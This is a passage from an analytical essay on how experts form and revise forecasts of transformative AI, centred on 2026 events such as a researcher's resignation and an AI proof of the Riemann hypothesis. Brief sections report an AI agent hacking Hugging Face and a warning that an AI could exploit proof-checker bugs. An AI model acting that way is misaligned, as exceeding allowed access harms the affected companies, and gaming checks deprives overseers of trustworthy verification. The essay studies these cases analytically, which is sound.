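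She also points out that people have acted on other risks without any single alarm. Bans on ozone-damaging chemicals followed a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but small groups had already been worried and investigating. Biologists held the Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA after a few of them became concerned about some experiments, while others objected until the end. In Grace's account, concern usually spreads step by step. In a fire, for example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another thinks so, and someone goes to look. Each person who leaves the building makes it less embarrassing for the next person to leave.

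Somebody decides in advance how much smoke should set off a fire alarm and what people should then do, at a time when being cautious doesn't look like being scared. Grace suggests building the equivalent for AI, with a measure, a threshold, a specific precaution and an authority that people will listen to. Choosing warning signs in advance is based on the same idea.

Grace's most important objection is that the experiment doesn't show that groups are generally too calm. Three people who all find the smoke doubtful have more evidence than one, and perhaps people on their own overreact. But she doesn't think the gradual process is clearly good enough either. She suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late.

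### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. By the following weekend, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had endorsed it, Business Today reports.

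This looks a lot like Grace's account. Most of these people had not suddenly changed their minds. In July, Amodei and several other leading figures had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", but it said only that society might need the option of buying time, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Two months later they were asking for a slowdown. The trigger was a resignation, not a new benchmark record, and it followed news that an OpenAI model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Grace had predicted that common knowledge was more likely to come from a social event than a technical one. She thought Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo beating the best human Go players was.

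Yudkowsky was right that agreement would not follow. Coxon's post, viewed more than 125 million times, made it widely known that some people building AI are afraid, but it did not show that their fear was justified. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said today's systems are nowhere near humans' general abilities, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought matching human skills comprehensively would take years, if not decades. Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed what he called "hand-wringing about safety".

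Grace had also expected something like this. Once a worry becomes the mark of a group, members get support for voicing it and outsiders for mocking it. After that, embarrassment about speaking first explains much less of the disagreement. It may explain why some insiders waited until September, but Mitchell and West weren't silent, and they disagree about the evidence.

### What only the laboratories can see

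Insiders may have better evidence. They can use models that nobody outside has tried and see how much faster their own research is going, while outsiders have to estimate what those models can do and how much the research has sped up.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed persuaded several forecasters to bring their dates forward, but readers can't check most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had left out. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put the redacted evidence together, and much of it had several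 plausible readings.

Outsiders can also be wrong about basic facts. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of this training compute had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that recent gains owed much to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He added that progress could speed up even without much larger training runs if AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

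Outsiders who overestimate the growth in a company's computing power will underestimate how much its algorithms have improved, which can distort their forecasts. Suppose a new model is as good as the old methods would have produced with 12 times the previous model's computing power. An outsider who thinks the company used four times as much will credit algorithms with a threefold gain. If the company used only twice as much, the gain from algorithms was sixfold. The outsider may then expect progress to slow when money and electricity run short, although computing power mattered less than it seemed. If the outsider's estimates of computing power were all too high by the same factor, the estimated growth rate would still be right.

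Some of the laboratories' secret numbers are less informative than outsiders might hope. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before companies train it further to be useful. OpenAI had published its own record the month before. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than its later model o3, at 0.876 against 0.902 (lower is better). Yet IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Reinforcement learning had improved o3 in ways that the loss doesn't measure, so an outsider with only the loss figures would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

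### Proposals for disclosure

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wants companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Companies now usually publish scores when they release a model, so a company could have a much stronger model without disclosing it. She would also like to know what share of a company's software changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. Outsiders would learn more from this than from the usual claims about how much code AI writes, because it shows how far people have stopped checking that code. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports that she also wants companies to run randomised trials of how much new AI tools help their own staff.

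Anthropic has proposed something similar. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations roughly the same access as its own risk teams.

Any figures that companies publish also inform their competitors. Companies could give their figures to an intermediary that publishes only an industry total, but Cotra thinks there are so few companies that people would guess whose figures were whose. They could also report in confidence to a government agency, as banks do to a central bank, but she doubts that a small agency without enough technical staff could interpret the data quickly or convince everyone else in time. She compares this to fighting COVID-19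 with only the government able to see the infection figures.

Cotra seems right that confidential reporting would do little to help experts agree, though it could still help a government act. Resident evaluators are a reasonable compromise, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that their usefulness depends heavily on what the company lets them publish. If they can publish only their conclusions, a sceptic still can't see the evidence and has to trust the evaluators, though that is better than having to trust the company.

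### Who gains from bold claims, and who from caution

A company that says it is close to transformative AI may find it easier to raise money, hire researchers and get the attention of governments. Even warnings can help. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes this but suspects some candidates mention such practices because they want the job.

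Experts also have good reasons to understate in public how near or dangerous they think transformative AI is. A researcher who predicts AGI too early may look foolish for years. A company that calls its product dangerous invites regulation and can frighten investors, and Business Today reports that AI shares fell after the calls for a slowdown in September. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, outsiders who discount public warnings as hype may be adjusting in the wrong direction.

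These incentives don't all push toward the same forecast. Nvidia, for example, benefits if customers believe both that AI is extremely powerful and that nobody needs to slow it down, and Jensen Huang has said both. He may well believe both claims, but his statements are weak evidence for them.

Sceptics bring the same charge against Anthropic. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software blogger's post on Tech Trenches, discusses an announcement Amodei made eleven days after the company's shares began trading. He said Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Nobody outside the company could check the old date or the new one, and the shares rose by about 7% that morning. The blogger acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, and believes there was some delay, because the prospectus had mentioned one and a false statement there would carry legal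 risk.

### Telling belief from interest

A statement is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would be much less likely to make it. Suppose that an executive who fears AI has a 60% chance of calling it dangerous in public, and one who only wants attention has a 40% chance. The warning would then raise a 50% estimate that the executive is sincere to only 60%. But suppose a sincere employee has a 10% chance of resigning and giving up valuable shares, and an insincere one has a 1% chance. A resignation would raise a 50% estimate that the employee is sincere to 91%.

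Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He may have wanted influence, but he gave up a lot of money, so he very probably meant what he wrote. He may still have been wrong about his colleagues, because the people who chose to confide their fears in him may not be typical. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to win would lead to later.

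Companies are harder to judge, because they do many things at once. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Amodei, listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei later defended the company with a list of costly choices, including holding back its model Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced some of them. A company whose leaders believe that AI is both powerful and dangerous, and that rivals will build it anyway, might do everything on both lists.

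A company that fears AI may still keep building it, because stopping alone would give up its lead and might not make the world any safer. The same problem applies to the argument by David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow down themselves instead of asking the government to step in. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Kaplan gave this reason when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its models outran its safety measures. The reason may be sincere, but it is also very convenient for Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell from the decision alone whether it is sincere.

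Comparing what the same people say when their interests differ would provide better evidence. Researchers could test Coxon's claim directly by asking laboratory staff, in an anonymous survey, for their timelines and whether they give the same ones in public. They could ask again after people have left and sold their shares. If the short timelines came from self-interest, the later answers should be longer.

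Even a perfect test of whether people sincerely hold a belief wouldn't show whether the belief is accurate. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to take a job building it, so they would be overrepresented at the laboratories even if the evidence there were no better than anywhere else.

### How honest researchers can form camps

Disagreement can last even when nobody hides evidence or has anything to gain. The philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall showed this with a computer model in *Scientific Polarization* (2018). In their example, doctors choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that could be slightly better or slightly worse, but is in fact better. Doctors who think the new treatment is better use it and report their results honestly to everyone. The others stick with the old treatment and produce no evidence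 about the new one.

Everyone hears every result, but they put less trust in results from people whose beliefs are far from their own. O'Connor and Weatherall made a doctor's confidence that a colleague's data are real equal to

*1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)*

Here *p* is the probability the doctor gave such data beforehand, *d* is the distance between the two doctors' beliefs, and *m* is the general level of mistrust. If the two agree completely, *d* is zero and the doctor accepts the data fully. If *d × m* reaches 1, the doctor's confidence in the data stays at *p*, so the report has no effect.

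Suppose that *m* is 2, and that Ann, Ben and Cal are 95%, 60% and 30% sure that the new treatment is better. Ann reports results that have a 60% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 40% chance if it is worse. If they fully trusted her data, Ben would move to 69% and Cal to 39%. But Ben is 35 points from Ann, so he discounts her data and moves only to 63%. Cal is 65 points away, so he ignores it and stays at 30%.

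Cal still gives some weight to Ben's results, so Ben might persuade him. But Ben is moving toward Ann, and if he passes 80% while Cal is still at 30%, Cal will ignore him too. After that, nothing will change Cal's mind, because he doesn't use the new treatment himself. Permanent splits like this became more common in the simulations as mistrust increased.

None of the doctors is being silly. When a colleague's conclusion looks badly mistaken, it makes some sense to wonder about the data behind it. Researchers who doubt that AI can do research may reason this way about reports from Anthropic, particularly when they can't see the evidence. They may also be less likely to try the newest agents on their own work, just as Cal never tries the new treatment.

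The model shows only that this could happen. Real researchers don't reduce their trust by a fixed formula, and they can check some results for themselves. They can accept a computer-verified proof without trusting Anthropic, but they do have to trust it about how productive its staff have become. Outside evaluators could take Ben's role for that kind of evidence, as long as they aren't seen as members of Ann's camp.

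## Warning signs named in advance and what happened when they came

After a striking AI result comes out, everyone can see which side it helps, and that can influence how much they think it means. One remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on an event that would show that transformative AI is near, and then wait to see whether it happens.

People have been naming warning signs of transformative AI for decades, mostly without agreeing on anything precise. One of the best known, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came on November 20, 2026. Within two days, prominent researchers drew opposite conclusions from it.

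### Choosing a canary

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses "canaries" to mean early milestones in AI that make many later ones possible. The term comes from the birds coal miners took underground because bad air affected them before it affected people. Cremer and Whittlestone were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts for dates, because a date doesn't explain why experts disagree or what would change their minds.

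The method starts from an event that somebody is worried about. The organisers ask experts what currently prevents it, and question each one only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines seem to lack. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone that AI would have to reach.

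Next, the experts draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. They can draw separate graphs and merge them in discussion, or draw one together and vote where they can't agree. The canaries are the milestones that have many arrows leading out of them or are the only route to something important.

Suppose the worry is that AI will manipulate voters. The organisers would interview online campaign managers, who might explain that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language specialists would then map the skills a convincing bot needs. If most of those skills depended on recognising sentiment, a regulator could watch for progress on that.

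Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on AI that performs like an average adult at the cognitive work the economy needs. They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience, but drew the graph themselves, so they present it only as an illustration. It gave three candidates:

- forming abstract representations that can be separated and recombined, which they thought would underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning
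- flexible memory, which would make continual learning possible
- reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as numbers and intentions

The graph is still useful five years later. An AI that proves famous theorems has presumably acquired the first ability or found a way around it. The second looks incomplete, since Hassabis listed continual learning and memory as unsolved in April 2026. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Someone who accepted the graph in 2021 could now say that one warning sign has probably appeared and another has not, which is more informative than arguing about whether AGI is here.

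But two people could argue for years about whether a model that keeps notes in a file has "flexible memory." Everyone could tell whether someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had worked out what a proof by an AI would imply.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge other difficulties. A wrong graph would direct attention to the wrong research, a good one might show developers what to work on next, and a warning is useless if the remaining milestones follow too quickly. They would rather have some false alarms than miss a real warning, so they suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary. A low threshold makes sense for a regulator deciding what to monitor, but it is a drawback for settling an argument, because a sign that often appears when nothing is coming has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

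*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises an earlier list of three warning signs, which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed in 2020: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Today's chatbots clearly meet the last of these. But the signs had no stated probabilities attached, so nobody had to change a forecast when this one appeared.

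### Attaching an action to the sign

An *if-then commitment* is a pledge to take specific action if a particular warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under such a commitment, a developer whose model has a certain dangerous ability must delay the model until certain protections are in place.

Suppose the ability is guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer first needs a test for it, which should give a positive result somewhat before the model has the ability, because the model may improve between tests. The developer also has to say which protections would be enough, such as security that keeps thieves from copying the model, and who will check them.

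People with very different timelines can sign the same commitment, because they only have to agree that the action would be right if the trigger came. Someone who gives the trigger a 2% chance of coming this decade expects the promise to be almost no burden, while someone who gives it 60% gets a protection they badly want. Agreeing on the action may still leave their forecasts as far apart as before.

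The promise also becomes hard to keep when it matters, which gives whoever made it a reason to reinterpret it or, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, drop it. A commitment is much stronger if the company that made it can't rewrite it.

### Chess, Go and the Turing test

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It won largely by examining around 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter had already concluded, after a match the year before, that chess didn't require the kind of thought he had assumed.

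Go has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach to chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat the best human Go players, but Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016. AlphaGo had learned much of its skill from data and practice, and a successor used similar methods to master chess. Its win therefore revealed more about AI in general than Deep Blue's had. But in 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

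In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if people who exchange typed messages with it can't reliably tell it from a human. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at one event, mostly by giving them reasons to excuse its mistakes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, and they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. By then few researchers still treated the test as decisive.

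When sceptics dismiss a test that a machine has passed, people who expect transformative AI soon accuse them of moving the goalposts. Sceptics reply that a machine's success can show that the test was poor. They were clearly right about chess, because people on both sides could see that Deep Blue's skill carried over to nothing else. The accusation is fair when sceptics have no reason to reject a test except that a machine passed it.

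People who give up a test should also trust their judgment about such tests less. Suppose a person is 80% sure, each time, that no machine could pass a certain test without general intelligence. If machines then pass three such tests without it, and the three judgments were independent, the person had given that outcome a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. They are probably worse at choosing tests than they thought, so they should be less confident the next time they say that AI can't do something without a fundamental breakthrough. The same record should make enthusiasts less confident that the next milestone means AGI.

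### What people expected of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A simple formula estimates that there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if Riemann was right, the estimate can be wrong by only about a million.

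Some people had named an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes this in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). He had also planned to cite a 2019 blog post by Scott Alexander, but when he checked, it was about a different problem. Even a careful person can misremember which signs people named, so it is worth writing them down.

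Terence Tao, widely considered the best living mathematician, said in March 2026 that the problem was a good test because mathematicians were fairly sure that solving it would take a new type of mathematics or an unsuspected connection between two fields. Most people also expected it to take a long time. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected it around 2035, although many of them don't update their forecasts regularly. Tao gave his own estimate 35 days before the announcement. According to thezvi, he said the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* gives a milder version, in which he suggested that people and AI might solve it together in 2050.

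These estimates came in the middle of an extraordinary run of results.

| 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproves a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years |
| August | Claude makes progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis |
| September 8 | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
| October 6 | OpenAI releases hundreds of solutions at once, including a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis |
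| November 20 | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announce a stronger Navier-Stokes result, and Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

Navier-Stokes and Riemann are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on Navier-Stokes when OpenAI announced its solution. The October release contained 706 results by one count and 722 manuscripts by another.

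The August result came from a request for Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt had produced a related result as a by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. By October an AI had proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from Riemann's line. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance is less than 1/2. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called the 3/8 result a colossal shock and the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

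Professional forecasters hadn't expected it either. Superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI.

### Who did what, and how others checked it

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, described the work in a four-page note. By his account, he pointed Claude toward combining two ideas from a simplified setting, one of which was already new, and found the right place to apply them to the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He singles out Claude's suggestion for how many theta lifts to chain together in the argument. Theta lifts are operations that carry a function from one highly symmetric setting to another. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI published a related idea, to November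 16.

IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge also admitted he hadn't mastered some of the mathematics in the proof. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. That seems about right, because Claude did things that Alpöge couldn't have done, but the proof doesn't show that Claude would have found the same route without guidance.

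The proof is too long for anyone to read, so Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel is an old-fashioned, completely literal program that works nothing like Claude, so one AI wasn't checking another's work.

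A Lean proof can mislead people if the code proves a different statement from the one they care about. Two comparison tools checked for this and confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. A hidden assumption could also make a proof worthless. Sutherland, who had given the warning in 2024, recompiled all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

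Finally, Lean's kernel might have a bug. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warned that past bugs had in effect let Lean accept a proof that 0 = 0 + 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit such flaws. He still bet that the Riemann proof would stand, because no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. To guard against kernel bugs, the checkers ran the proof through several independently written kernels. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

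Nobody had to trust Anthropic about the result, so people argued almost entirely about what it meant. That makes this case an unusually clear test of how people interpret evidence.

### Five readings of one proof

Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the obvious canary for dangerously advanced AI. Before the proof, he wrote, one could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it, but this was the problem people had most often named in advance. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but comes off a production line that could soon make weapons-grade uranium. He assumes that the methods will work on "anything you can definitely test", and that improvements to AI can be tested.

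Yudkowsky's argument only requires mathematical skill to carry over to AI research, which could then produce the other skills. It is weakest on whether AI research can be tested as easily as mathematics. A computer can check a step in a proof almost immediately, but testing a new training method on a large model can take weeks and a lot of computing power, and choosing which method to try takes judgment that no program can grade.

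Häggström shares Yudkowsky's premise and defends it against the common reply that the hypothesis must have been easier to prove than everyone thought. He quotes Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's longtime colleague, who accepts the reply but adds that much more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than everyone thinks. Soares's point is a good answer to anyone who uses the reply to dismiss the proof, but it doesn't establish that such algorithms exist.

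Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* that models are already clever enough to automate AI research, because it demands less intelligence than the proof did. He calls the proof the hardest intellectual feat ever achieved and the discovery of the atomic bomb a "homework problem" by comparison. He says AI lacks only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" to outperform the best people in every field. He points out that AI mastered a hard school mathematics competition in late 2024 and became very good at coding and cybersecurity over the next two years.

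Wang assumes that there is one scale of intellectual difficulty and that a mind that reaches the top can do everything below. The history of chess is a reason to doubt this, because tasks that people find very hard can be easy for machines, and the reverse. His examples also come from fields where a computer can often grade the result. And "experimentation" is a large exception. Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world experiments to be one of the main things that slow AI down, so they could accept Wang's list of what remains and still disagree with him by decades.

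When Elon Musk welcomed the world to the singularity, LeCun replied that it was a strange superintelligence that still couldn't drive a car anywhere in any conditions, something most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. Robots also can't match what an eight-year-old does without training. NDTV (2026) also quotes people who objected that a teenager has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun assumes that real intelligence shows in how quickly a system learns to deal with the physical world, and that skill with symbols is little evidence of intelligence.

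LeCun was already making the comparison with teenage drivers in 2022, and Etzioni had put autonomous driving on his list of canaries two years before that, so it would be unfair to accuse LeCun of moving the goalposts. But his reply doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument, because an AI doesn't need to drive to do AI research.

According to *Understanding AI*, the proof could mean that superintelligence is terrifyingly close, or that the intelligence needed for it doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. In the second case, AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The number theorist Andrew Granville gives a reason to expect the second case in Standart's *AI реши задача на хилядолетието с награда за 1 милион долара*. He says mathematics suits AI because one can tell the computer exactly what the goal is, which one can't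 do for a beautiful poem. But *Understanding AI* adds that improving AI models looks rather similar to this kind of mathematics. If so, the proof could be strong evidence of faster AI research but weak evidence about most jobs.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, question whether the milestone has been passed. They argue that mathematicians should be able to understand and share a proof, so that anyone could in principle check it without trusting someone else, and that millions of lines of code only a machine can follow don't meet that standard. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University similarly complained that the point of mathematics is to find out why something is true.

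This is a claim about the purpose of mathematics, and one can accept it without changing any forecast. To argue from it to longer timelines, one must also assume that an AI which finds correct answers without giving insight will be useful only where a correct answer is enough. A correct answer is enough for a lot of valuable work, including much of programming. The objection also may not last. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that by early December people had cut the proof to 300,000 lines, and in one version to 76,000, and that some leading mathematicians were beginning to understand it.

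Four of these readings depend on how far skill carries over from checkable work, and we can look for evidence of that directly. *Defector* expects AI to be weaker in fields that rely less on deduction and more on experiments, and cites an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. On November 25, however, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran presented a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra, though it is far from a complete theory. The best evidence would come from testing the model behind the Riemann proof on ordinary work, but Anthropic hasn't released that model.

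### Who changed a forecast

Very few people published a probability both before and after the proof. The clearest case is Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. In September he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*). By the end of November he had raised his estimate for AGI by 2028 to 65% (Inc. Russia).

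Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he would accept that it had arrived if a system passed a full set of tests of those tasks and teams with complete access to it then searched for months without finding a weak point. This criterion is much better than most because it specifies in advance how hard sceptics may look for failures.

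Going from 50% to 65% raises the odds from 1:1 to about 1.9:1, so everything Legg learned in those weeks had a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The same ratio would take observer A from 20% to 32% and observer B from 2% to just under 4%. It isn't clear how much of Legg's change was due to the proof. *Inc. Russia* links the change to a series of scientific results in November but doesn't quote Legg's reasons.

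Hassabis and the *AI 2027* team had also brought their dates forward that autumn, but before the proof. Mowshowitz wrote that he "mostly did not update", because earlier results in mathematics had already persuaded him. Someone who had adjusted properly in advance would react like this, but so would someone who didn't want to change a forecast, and readers can tell which only from a forecast published before the event.

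The largest measured change was in a prediction market on P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The market's probability that someone would settle the question before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week, multiplying the odds by about 19. Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction but thought 5% had been too low. The traders were revising their view of AI in mathematics, which isn't what experts mainly disagree about.

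### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI's technology hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some people saw this as an early sign of AI slipping out of human control. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, disagreed. *The Week* quotes them as calling the hack a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI that had nothing to do with an emerging superintelligence. They think the incident sounded like an awakening because people easily imagine a mind behind a system that talks like a person.

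The two readings are compatible. Poor security can explain how the agent could do harm, but not why it used the opportunity. Bad security at a company is about as likely whether or not AI is becoming dangerous, so learning of it should hardly change anyone's view. It would be much more informative to know whether the agent went against its instructions, whether weaker models do the same when they get a similar chance, and whether such behaviour continues after the company improves its security. The two sides could have agreed on those questions before any incident and argued afterwards about the answers.

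### What an advance agreement has to contain

The agreement has to describe the event precisely enough that both sides will know whether it has happened. "AI proves the Riemann hypothesis" is too vague, because it doesn't say how much a mathematician may help or who decides that the proof is valid. The Lean community certified the proof within a day, but the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Relying on the Clay prize instead of the Lean community would therefore have delayed settlement of the agreement from November 2026 to late 2028 at the earliest.

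It also needs a date. Almost everyone expected an AI to prove the hypothesis eventually, so the timing carried most of the information.

Next, each side states how likely the event is by that date if transformative AI is near, and how likely if it isn't. Both estimates are needed because an event that someone gives a 0.5% chance in one case and a 0.4% chance in the other would astonish them but still be very weak evidence. Suppose that in 2025 observers A and B had written down these invented figures for a proof by the end of 2026.

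| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a proof if transformative AI is within ten years | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of a proof if it is not | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a proof | 10 | 2 |
| Probability of transformative AI within ten years, beforehand | 20% | 2% |
| The same after a proof | 71% | 4% |
| The same if no proof comes | 19% | 2% |

Since a proof would raise both probabilities, its absence must lower them, though B's falls too little to show in the table. Both drops are small because even A thought a proof so soon was unlikely.

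Lastly, the two sides list what won't count. B knew in 2025 that a computer can check a proof, so B can't later use that as a reason to ignore one. If it matters to B, B's ratio should already reflect it, which may be why that ratio is only 2. B can require in advance that the proof be short enough for people to understand, or that no mathematician suggest the approach, but then A may choose a different ratio. A, in turn, shouldn't count an announcement that nobody outside the company can check, and should treat hundreds of results that one new method produces in a single day as one sign.

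Even with all this in place, the proof would have widened the gap between A and B from 18 percentage points to 67. But they would know that this was because B doubts that mathematical skill carries over to other work, so the next event should test that. They might choose a trial in which expert reviewers, who don't know which papers come from AI agents, accept the agents' research as often as that of experienced scientists by the end of 2027. B thinks this is very unlikely unless AI is becoming generally capable, and might give it a ratio of 20. A, who already believes that the skill carries over, would be less surprised and might give it a ratio of 4. If the agents succeeded, A would go from 71% to 91% and B from 4% to 45%, and the gap between them would begin to close.

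## Asking experts: surveys and repeated panels

A and B could compare their estimates because they were only two people. A survey collects estimates from hundreds or thousands of people who never discuss them, and someone then has to combine the estimates into one "expert view". AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and the date it reports depends on whom it asks, how it words the milestone and how it combines the answers.

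### Who gets an invitation, and who answers

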